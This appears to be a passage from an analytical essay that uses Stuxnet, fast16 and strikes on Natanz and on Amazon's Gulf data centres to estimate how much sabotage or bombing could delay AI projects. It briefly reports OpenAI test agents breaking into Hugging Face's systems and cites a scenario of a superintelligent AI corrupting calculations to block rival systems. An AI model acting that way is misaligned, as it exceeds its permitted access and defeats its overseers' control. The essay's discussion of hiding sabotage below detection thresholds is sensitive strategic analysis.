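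Iran lost about three months of production and perhaps half a year of expansion to Stuxnet, so "some years" is a lot to expect from a similar operation. No covert attack on Natanz held up the whole programme for years. The proposal doesn't rest on covert sabotage alone, however, and after 2025 the threat of more bombing may itself have kept Iran from rebuilding. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat the effectiveness of sabotage against AI projects as an open research question. They also ask how long a country would need to build a data centre or to produce AI chips itself. Without those figures, the evidence from Natanz applies only to the parts of the problem where AI compute resembles an enrichment plant.

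### Losing shared power or cooling

The blackout of April 2021 hit dozens of cascades at once because they all depended on the same power system. Data centres have the same weakness because thousands of chips share a power supply and a cooling system, and when either fails, even undamaged chips have to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues name both systems as possible targets.

A large training run may be more vulnerable to sabotage than an enrichment plant. Each cascade at Natanz enriches uranium separately, so a plant with half its cascades running still produces about half its usual output. The chips in a training run must stay synchronized, so losing some can stop the rest until engineers rearrange the work.

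The comparison is much weaker for what happens after power returns. At Natanz, broken or uninspected centrifuges probably kept many cascades idle long after workers had repaired the cables. Chips have no rotors to crash, usually survive a sudden loss of power, and slow down or switch off when they get too hot. The outage should therefore last about as long as it takes to restore power or cooling, which would be longer if the data centre needed large equipment that nobody had in stock.

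The effect also depends on what else the victim owns. Suppose a company has five equal sites and one is dark for two months:

2 months × 1/5 = 0.4 months of computing

That is less than two weeks of the company's total work. But if its most important training run was at that site and the company can't move it, the resulting model is two months late. So Natanz is a good guide to how many machines one fault can stop, but a poor guide to how long they would stay off.

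### Damage to the means of production

The 2020 explosion did not stop any running centrifuges, but it probably delayed mass assembly by two years or more, far longer than the 2021 blackout held up output.

Losing a factory that makes AI chips would probably have a similar effect. Installed chips would keep working, and a rival with enough of them could finish its current project, but it would get fewer new chips for later models. Chip factories also depend on precision equipment that is hard to replace, as the assembly building did. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of "months or years" is in line with Iran's experience, although they give no calculation for it and refer to blocking the supply chain in general, not to destroying a factory.

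Iran made up for some of its loss by installing IR-2m centrifuges, many of them probably from storage. A company that uses its chips as soon as they arrive has no such reserve, so it would notice a shortage sooner. This suggests that Natanz could understate how long sabotage would delay such a company.

The strongest lesson from Natanz about the length of a delay rests mainly on one explosion, at the centrifuge assembly building. That explosion is a poorer guide to who would suffer from an attack on a chip factory. The assembly building made centrifuges only for Iran, whereas a leading chip factory supplies customers in many countries. Hendrycks and colleagues describe Taiwan as central to AI chip production and warn that rising tensions there could have "extensive consequences". An attacker that stopped production there might slow its own AI companies as much as its rival's, which makes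 such an attack much less useful for slowing a single rival.

### Ordinary faults as cover

Stuxnet stayed hidden for so long partly because IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway. AI training also goes wrong without sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, and that this would help hide sabotage.

An unintentional flaw in a training method can make a model considerably worse. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a recent example in his newsletter, *Import AI 457*. It involves Muon, an optimizer, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal values during training. Tilde Research found that Muon could permanently disable some of a model's neurons, the small units that do its calculations. In the parts of the model they examined, more than one in four neurons were effectively dead after 500 training steps.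 A 1.1-billion-parameter model that they trained with a corrected optimizer scored 10 points higher on a standard test of knowledge than one trained with Muon.

That model is tiny by current standards, and the flaw may matter less in larger ones. Still, training with Muon appeared to work, so its users would have had no obvious reason to look for a fault. A saboteur who caused a loss of similar size might go unnoticed for some time.

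AI engineers should be able to find such a fault faster than Iran's engineers, whose screens showed false readings. They can record every step of a run and repeat a short stretch to see whether they get the same result.

Staying hidden also limits the damage, because the losses have to look like normal variation. Suppose a company would overlook a 5 percent loss of efficiency. Two years of undetected sabotage would then cost it about five weeks:

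104 weeks × 0.05 ≈ 5 weeks

The delay would be longer if the company learned only at the end of a run that its model was poor, because it would have lost the whole run and would still have to find out why. The lesson that faults can hide sabotage therefore carries over fairly well, but a long period without detection doesn't imply a long delay.

### fast16 and corrupted calculations

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) is the first published analysis of fast16, a sabotage program whose main parts date from 2005. The program introduced what SentinelOne describes as small but systematic errors into the results of high-precision engineering software, whereas Stuxnet was built to break equipment. It also spread to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would probably have got the same wrong answer.

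SentinelOne could not say for certain which software was the target. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed two targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. It found that fast16 interfered only with certain simulations of high explosives, almost certainly those of a nuclear detonation. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* quotes David Albright saying the evidence points to Iran, though he could not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

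SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, which is right if one counts from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. Symantec counts from when Stuxnet first became active and puts the gap at about two years. Since work on Stuxnet had begun by November 2005, Zero Day is probably right that the two programs were developed at about the same time.

Nobody has measured how much delay fast16 caused, and it isn't known whether its victims found the program. Symantec thinks it would likely have delayed the construction of a weapon, but says that how the victims reacted "remains unclear". Albright thinks it would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale, because engineers would have kept trying to fix a design that might have been sound. He doubts that the false results led to a dangerous mistake in real equipment.

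The two accounts also differ on how noticeable the errors were. Albright thought engineers would not have found it strange if fast16 lowered the correct values by 1 to 5 percent. Symantec found that the reductions could become far larger as a simulation progressed, and thought an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent.

fast16's code contains some indirect evidence that the sabotage had an effect. The code covers up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the users may have gone back to the older version when they saw odd results. If so, they lost at least the time they spent looking for a fault in the software. But this relies on a guess about the order in which the developers wrote the code, and there are no inspectors' figures to check it against.

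Sabotage that corrupts calculations is a closer parallel to an attack on AI training than sabotage that breaks centrifuge rotors, because training is a very large calculation. A plant with a broken centrifuge loses the machine and its future output. Corrupting a calculation leaves every machine running, but the results may be worthless, and so may any decision based on them. The victim has to discover that something is wrong, decide which results it can still trust, and redo the rest, although it has no machines to replace.

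SentinelOne warns that very expensive computing work of national importance could face this kind of sabotage, and gives advanced physics, cryptography and nuclear research as examples. Clark made the connection to AI, but his scenario was a superintelligent AI using such errors to prevent rival systems from being built, rather than one government slowing another.

According to SentinelOne, checking the results on a separate system would defeat an attack like fast16. An AI company can't afford to repeat its largest training runs in full, but it can repeat samples of them on independent equipment.

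A modest shortfall would be harder to recognise in a new AI model than in a physics simulation, because physicists know roughly what a simulation should show, but nobody knows in advance exactly how good a new model will be. However, fast16 attacked software that needed high precision, while AI companies routinely train models with heavily rounded numbers, and the models tolerate small errors. An error large enough to spoil a model might therefore be large enough to notice. fast16 is good evidence that states have tried to slow a rival by corrupting its calculations, but it provides no basis for estimating the delay.

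### Discovery and hardening

A method of sabotage usually loses value once the victim finds it, as Stuxnet did. AI companies should be able to respond quickly to a known software flaw, because they can update the software at many sites without building new underground halls.

OpenAI's response to an incident in July 2026 is a partial example. AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI then introduced closer monitoring, stricter isolation of its test environments and measures to reduce the weaknesses its models could exploit. These changes were meant to contain its own models, but some would also hinder an outside saboteur. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja had called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". That description may no longer fit OpenAI, so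 anyone relying on it for planning would have to check whether it still holds.

Hardening can delay a project. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a standard one, which would add several years. Iran's slow move of centrifuge assembly under a mountain supports their point. But Iran used an interim workshop during the move, and a company could likewise keep using its existing data centres while it built a safer one.

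Saboteurs can also change their methods, as they did at Natanz, where explosions followed the Stuxnet worm. A method also stays useful while it is undiscovered. Someone uploaded the fast16 malware to a public virus-scanning site in October 2017, and in 2026 almost none of the antivirus products there flagged it. The lesson about hardening holds well for a particular method after its discovery, but the record doesn't show that hardening ends a campaign.

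### Early damage estimates

The incentives that distorted the first estimates of the damage at Natanz would also apply after an attack on an AI company. The attacker would have reason to exaggerate the damage, and the company would want to play it down to reassure customers and investors.

Outsiders would find the estimates harder to check than they did at Natanz, because no agency publishes regular counts of the working chips in a company's data centres. Most of what outsiders know about the delay from OpenAI's security incidents comes from the company itself. OpenAI says that its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how long the delays were.

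The difficulty of estimating delay carries over almost completely to commercial AI compute. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, and that wide range covers only one part of the response. Estimating the delay to an unreleased model would be much harder, because it requires knowing when the company would otherwise have finished. This problem affects estimates such as "some years" and "months or years" as much as any figure that officials might give after an attack.

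### Stopping as a precaution

A victim may lose time by stopping its own work. Iran halted production for about six days in November 2010, possibly to clear Stuxnet from its control systems, and lost at most two weeks of production.

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 lasted longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, says that after the Hugging Face incident the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training of its next model, Astra. The company also stopped using its most advanced models on its research computers for any work that let them run code or reach the internet. It reviewed each use separately before allowing it to resume.

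On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had "critical" hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was also pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was reacting to what its own models had done or might be able to do, not to sabotage by a rival.

The largest training runs waited longest. Fortune reported on 18 August that they were still on hold, and OpenAI restarted the main one on 28 August. If they had stopped at the same time as the rest, they stood still for at least:

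14 days + 10 days = 24 days

OpenAI lost less than 24 days of computing, because smaller training runs and work on products continued and could use many of the chips. Iran's cascades, by contrast, produced nothing when it stopped feeding them gas. OpenAI's loss was mainly to its most advanced models, and even there it was limited, since the company released Astra that September (OpenAI, 2026). Without the pauses, the release might have come a few weeks earlier.

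The new precautions could end up costing more time than the pauses did. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that the added monitoring will take roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the models it watches. If a project had to provide that from a fixed number of chips, six months of work would take 1.2 months longer:

6 months × 0.2 = 1.2 months

That is close to an upper limit, because the figure applies only to the models being monitored and a company can buy more chips. Unlike a pause, though, the burden continues for as long as the monitoring does. Stuxnet had a similar lasting effect. Zero Day argues that even after its discovery, the worm kept undermining the Iranian engineers' confidence in their computers and equipment.

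A company that suspected a rival of corrupting its training might stop for much longer than OpenAI did. OpenAI knew that the problem came from its own models, whereas a victim of something like fast16 would first have to find out what the intruder had changed and whether earlier models were affected too. The stop could delay the company more than the damage itself did.

An attacker could not rely on this, however, because the victim decides whether to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he expected confidence in safety to "increasingly set the pace of AI progress", which suggests that his company would stop again. A government that believed it was losing a race might keep using systems it only half trusted. Iran resumed enrichment within a week, even though a foreign worm had entered the plant's control systems. It is therefore reasonable to expect a cautious victim to stop for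 several days to a few weeks, but neither case supports relying on a stop of months.

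## What does not carry over to commercial AI compute

Iran built its own centrifuges under sanctions and ran them at a few sites. AI companies buy chips on a world market, spread them over many sites and can rent more. These differences should shorten the delay from destroying installed chips, and the fast growth of AI compute shortens it further. These factors shorten it much less if the attacker also stops the supply of new chips. Some direct evidence comes from March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged several of Amazon's commercial data centres in the Gulf. Customers with good backups recovered within days, but nearly eight months later Amazon had still not restored the sites.

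### Buying and renting replacements

Iran could replace a lost centrifuge only from storage or its own workshops, whereas an American AI company that loses chips can order more and rent computing time from a cloud provider while it waits. Amazon, one of the largest providers, plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

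Renting replacement chips works best when only one company has lost its own. If an attack destroyed a large part of a country's AI compute, all the victims would bid for the same surviving machines. A company can also take chips from its customers and use them for training, which costs it revenue but requires no new hardware. Iran did something similar when it used its stored uranium to make up for lost capacity.

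American export controls restrict the chips China can buy. China has about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, according to one recent estimate, and some of that is smuggled or rented abroad. A Chinese company that lost its best chips would have trouble replacing them, so Iran's experience under sanctions is a better guide to China than to the United States.

Having many sites also protects AI companies less than it seems to, because they have been putting most of their new chips into a small number of very large data centres. A few dozen sites may soon hold most of a country's AI compute. That is still far more than the three enrichment plants Iran had in 2025. An explosion at one site would leave most of the industry working, but a bombing campaign might not.

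### The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the second war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close to a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres that are supposed to fail independently. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE offline.

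AWS's first forecast was far too short. On 2 March it expected restoring power and connections in the damaged Bahrain zone to take "at least a day", according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of the company's notices. Hours later it warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). By 30 April it expected the work to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on 26 October that service was still out in Bahrain and parts of the UAE. AWS plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

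At Natanz, most of the forecasts of delay that proved too long came from the attackers' side. Here AWS, the victim, gave a forecast that was too short, as one would expect from a company with worried customers. But AWS corrected itself the same night, and "at least a day" was only a minimum.

The number of broken computers seems too small to explain such a long outage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* describes an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. At the Dubai building that took a direct hit, 14 racks (cabinets of servers) were out of action and five more were affected. A large data centre holds hundreds or thousands of racks. Water from the fire-suppression system had also entered the building, and the cooling had failed. These figures are second-hand and may cover only part of the damage. If they are roughly right, damage to the building, its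 power and its cooling caused most of the outage. Chips should survive a power cut, but they may still be unusable for months without a working building.

Renewed attacks also interrupted the repairs. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that a second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Centrum.cz adds that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. Amazon also had little reason to rush new machines into a war zone when it could serve customers from elsewhere. Eight months is therefore a poor estimate of how long the repairs would take in peacetime,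 just as the 17 months since the bombing of Natanz are a poor estimate of how fast Iran could rebuild.

Many customers recovered while the damaged data centers were still down. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved to another region overnight and announced the next day that its services were fully restored, according to Centrum.cz. EnterpriseAM moved its website to another AWS region and filled in the missing data by hand from local copies. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most customers in Bahrain had left before the second zone failed. Careem was delayed by about a day, although the outage at the damaged sites has lasted most of a year.

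Customers who stayed did much worse. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on Amazon's machines, reported in May that workloads in Bahrain could not be moved to other regions or restored from backups (*Impaired Cluster Operations*, 2026). In September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones, saying that the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services "are designed to withstand". According to Centrum.cz, the zones of a region typically lie within about 100 kilometres of each other. That separation protects against a fire or a failed generator but not against a drone campaign.

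The data centres hit in the Gulf strikes were general-purpose ones serving banks, shops and websites. Careem needed a modest number of ordinary servers, and Amazon had those in other regions. A large AI training run needs many thousands of the best chips at once, connected by very fast links, and few sites could host one at short notice. The strikes are therefore good evidence of how long a damaged building can stay out of use, but weaker evidence of how quickly an AI company could move its most important work.

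### Checkpoints and surviving uranium

AI companies regularly save checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model from which training can resume. If a run fails suddenly after three months, a company that saves a checkpoint every hour loses at most an hour of training, plus the time needed to restart.

This differs less from Natanz than it seems, because Iran's enriched uranium largely survived the attacks, and with it most of the country's accumulated work. A company with a checkpoint from late in a training run is in much the same position as Iran with its 60 percent enriched uranium, since the company needs only enough working chips to finish the run.

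A company can copy a checkpoint to another continent and resume training there, which is not possible with uranium. It has to make the copy before the attack, which the customers who lost their data in Bahrain had not done. Each extra copy is another that a rival could steal, so some companies may keep fewer than they would need after an attack.

Checkpoints offer little protection against covert corruption of the calculations. If the fault began weeks before engineers notice it, every checkpoint since then contains its effects, and they have to find the last good one and restart from it. So checkpoints sharply reduce the delay from bombs and power cuts, but a company may still lose weeks of work to sabotage like fast16.

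### How growth shortens a delay

A plant that adds the same number of machines every month never catches up with where it would have been. If its deliveries continue as before, it stays behind by a constant amount:

lag = machines lost / machines added per month

If Natanz had kept adding about 150 centrifuges a month, its pace in late 2009, losing half of its 8,692 machines would have put it 29 months behind. It would still have been 29 months behind when it reached ten times its size before the loss.

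AI compute has been growing by a roughly constant factor, so each month's additions are larger than the last. Pilz and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that the performance of leading AI supercomputers was increasing about 2.5 times a year, or 8 percent a month. Suppose that a company's total capacity grows at this rate, that an attack destroys a share *f* of it, and that every later delivery still arrives on time. Taking the capacity just before the attack as 1, the company has this much after *t* years:

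capacity = e^(gt) − f

Here *g* is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. Without the attack, the company reaches *X* times its old capacity when e^(gt) equals X. With the attack, it has to wait until e^(gt) equals X + f. The difference between the two dates is:

lag = ln(1 + f/X) / g

If the attack destroys half of the chips, the company gets back to its old capacity after:

ln(1.5) / 0.92 ≈ 0.44 years ≈ 5.3 months

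It reaches ten times its old capacity only slightly late:

ln(1.05) / 0.92 ≈ 0.05 years ≈ 0.6 months

The table gives the lag for several levels of capacity. In the last column, deliveries also stop for six months and then resume where the schedule left off.

| Capacity, as a multiple of the level before the attack | When the company would have reached it without the attack | Lag, half of chips destroyed | Lag, 90 percent destroyed | Lag, half destroyed and no deliveries for six months |
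|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At once | 5.3 months | 8.4 months | 11.3 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 8.9 months |
| 5 | 21 months | 1.2 months | 2.2 months | 7.2 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 0.6 months | 1.1 months | 6.6 months |

The lag shrinks because the missing chips become small compared with each month's deliveries. Just after the attack, a month's deliveries add about 8 percent of the old capacity. By the time the company is ten times as large, a month's deliveries add nearly 80 percent of the old capacity, so the missing half equals less than three weeks of deliveries.

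The growth rate is uncertain, and the estimate by Pilz and colleagues describes the largest individual machines, not the total compute that any one company owns. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* offers a rough cross-check by equating a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At growth of 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take two and a half years. If one to two years is right, a company that lost half its chips would regain its old capacity in about two to four months instead of 5.3. If compute grew only 1.5 times a year, recovery would take a full year.

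The timing of an attack therefore matters a great deal. Destroying chips two or three years before a rival could train a particular model would hardly delay that model, whereas destroying them when the rival has almost enough would delay it by months. The attacker would have to know when the rival had reached that point and act before it finished.

### When the formula fails

The formula's most important assumption is that later deliveries arrive on time. A halt in deliveries adds its whole length to the lag at every level of capacity, as the last column of the table shows. If the factories then restarted at only half their planned output, the lag would grow further. A company that expects most of its future chips to come from factories that are still running therefore loses far more if those factories stop than if its present data centres burn down. The same difference appeared at Natanz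 between losing centrifuges and losing the building that assembled them, but fast growth makes it much larger for AI compute.

Power equipment can have the same effect. Chips that arrive on time are useless without a building, electricity and cooling. EnterpriseAM found some delays to new data centres in the Gulf. An industry consultant attributed them to supply problems, many caused by the large amount of construction worldwide and others by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. If an attacker destroyed large transformers that take a long time to replace, a company could have new chips in storage and no way to power them.

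Deliveries also depend on money. Suppose that a company pays for new chips with the income from its existing ones, so that losing half of them also halves every later delivery. It then stays behind by a constant amount:

ln(2) / 0.92 ≈ 0.76 years ≈ 9.1 months

A company with rich investors or government support could keep up its orders, but fear of another attack might deter investors and insurers. So far, the Gulf strikes have not had that effect on a large scale. EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI building projects in the region has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs. But one consultant who considered the Middle East one of the strongest markets at the start of the year now advises waiting. The UAE is considering spreading a planned five-gigawatt AI campus over several sites, which could slow construction. So could the underground and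 blast-resistant buildings that The Times of Israel reports are also under consideration.

The formula also measures capacity and leaves out the work a company would have done in the meantime. A research team with half its chips for five months runs fewer experiments, so it learns some things later than the formula implies. The formula does not apply to a single training run at a destroyed site, because the delay to that run depends on how soon the company can find another suitable site.

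### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

One researcher has built a quantitative model of how military strikes on AI compute would affect American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. It combines a forecast of each country's stock of chips with an assumption about how much computing a sufficiently advanced AI model would need. It also accounts for software improvements, which reduce the number of chips needed and depend partly on how much compute is available for research. The model then removes some of the existing chips or future supply and calculates how much later each country would develop such an AI. In these calculations, even extensive attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

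The size of the delay depends mainly on what the strikes destroy:

- **Existing data centres only.** Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's present compute has very little effect on the date, because so much new compute arrives every year.
- **Chip production only.** The largest delay is nearly ten times as long. It comes from striking early, and the effect weakens later, when the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs.
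- **Both together.** The largest delay is not much longer than from hitting production alone, but strikes remain effective until later in the race.
- **Continued strikes.** The attacker first destroys 90 percent of the chips and then 90 percent of the new ones that come into use each month. This delays progress far more than a single round.

The victim can offset much of this by pooling its surviving chips. In the model, the government gives 90 percent of the country's remaining and future compute to the leading company, which uses all of it for research and development. That nearly cancels the effect of a combined strike on data centres and chip production. After a strike on chip production alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. Iran had no similar option, because one state organisation already ran all its enrichment plants.

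These results agree with the growth formula about existing data centres and chip production, but this is weak confirmation because both assume that compute keeps growing quickly. The finding about pooling is more informative because it doesn't follow from growth. Most of a country's AI chips are normally used for something other than the leading company's research. In an emergency, the government could redirect them to that research within weeks if it had the legal power and the companies cooperated. But pooled chips at dozens of sites would not work together as well as the same number in one building, and a single national project would give the attacker one obvious target for the next strike.

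The model has serious weaknesses as a forecast. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would need, and the model's assumptions about how AI speeds up its own development have never been tested at anything near that scale. The model assumes that the victim keeps building at the planned pace whatever the cost, although its author expects attacks to scare off private investors. It also assumes that destroying the leading chip factories would remove most new supply for years. That is plausible, but the length of the delay depends heavily on how fast the factories could be rebuilt. Finally, the share of compute destroyed is an input to the model. Destroying that much would require hitting several dozen targets inside a nuclear-armed country, which the author thinks China would find almost impossible.

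The one-to-five-year range is therefore best read as the result of large, successful strikes under one set of assumptions about growth. It does not apply to covert sabotage of a few data centres, for which the model implies a much smaller delay. The author found no case in which strikes in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

### What nobody counts

Each country's chip count in the model has to be inferred from sales estimates and public lists of large data centres. For China, the model combines estimates of supply and demand, then reduces the result by about a third to allow for tighter controls. Before the 2025 bombing of Natanz, outsiders mainly lacked a count of the spare machines there, but with AI chips they are also unsure of the installed total.

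This makes it hard to plan a delay of a particular length, though it doesn't in itself make delays longer or shorter. An attacker who wants to set a rival back by a year has to know how much compute the rival would have left and how quickly it could get more. If the attacker underestimates either, the rival recovers early.

Cloud services are easier to observe than private training sites. Anyone renting a machine in Bahrain could tell that it had stopped, and MongoDB's notice independently confirmed much of what Amazon said. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services in the UAE on Amazon's public status page at the end of April. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no outside customers there and need not tell anyone how many chips are working.

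### Rival companies and the value of a month

Damage to Natanz slowed the whole Iranian programme because there was only one programme. The United States has several companies working on the most advanced AI, and stopping one leaves the others running. If the second company is two months behind the leader and keeps its pace, the country reaches any given level of capability at most two months late, even if the leader stops for a year:

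national delay = the smaller of the leader's delay and its lead over the next company

This makes it much harder to slow a country by attacking a single company, but it does not protect against the loss of a supplier that all the companies share, such as a chip factory.

A short delay may matter more in AI than it did for Iran's nuclear program. The months Iran lost to Stuxnet changed little, because Iran had apparently not decided to build a bomb. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which amounts to a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, a six-month delay to the United States would use up between a quarter and half of its lead. If AI systems come to do much of the research on their successors, a lead of a few months could put one rival further ahead of another than it does now.

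Whether the attacker gains from those months depends on how both sides use them. Iran began enriching to 60 percent within a week of the 2021 blackout. A government could likewise respond to an attack on its AI compute by giving its leading company money, chips and military protection it would otherwise have lacked. The strike model's author expects this kind of response and thinks it would make the time gained much less useful, especially to an attacker who wanted it for AI safety work.
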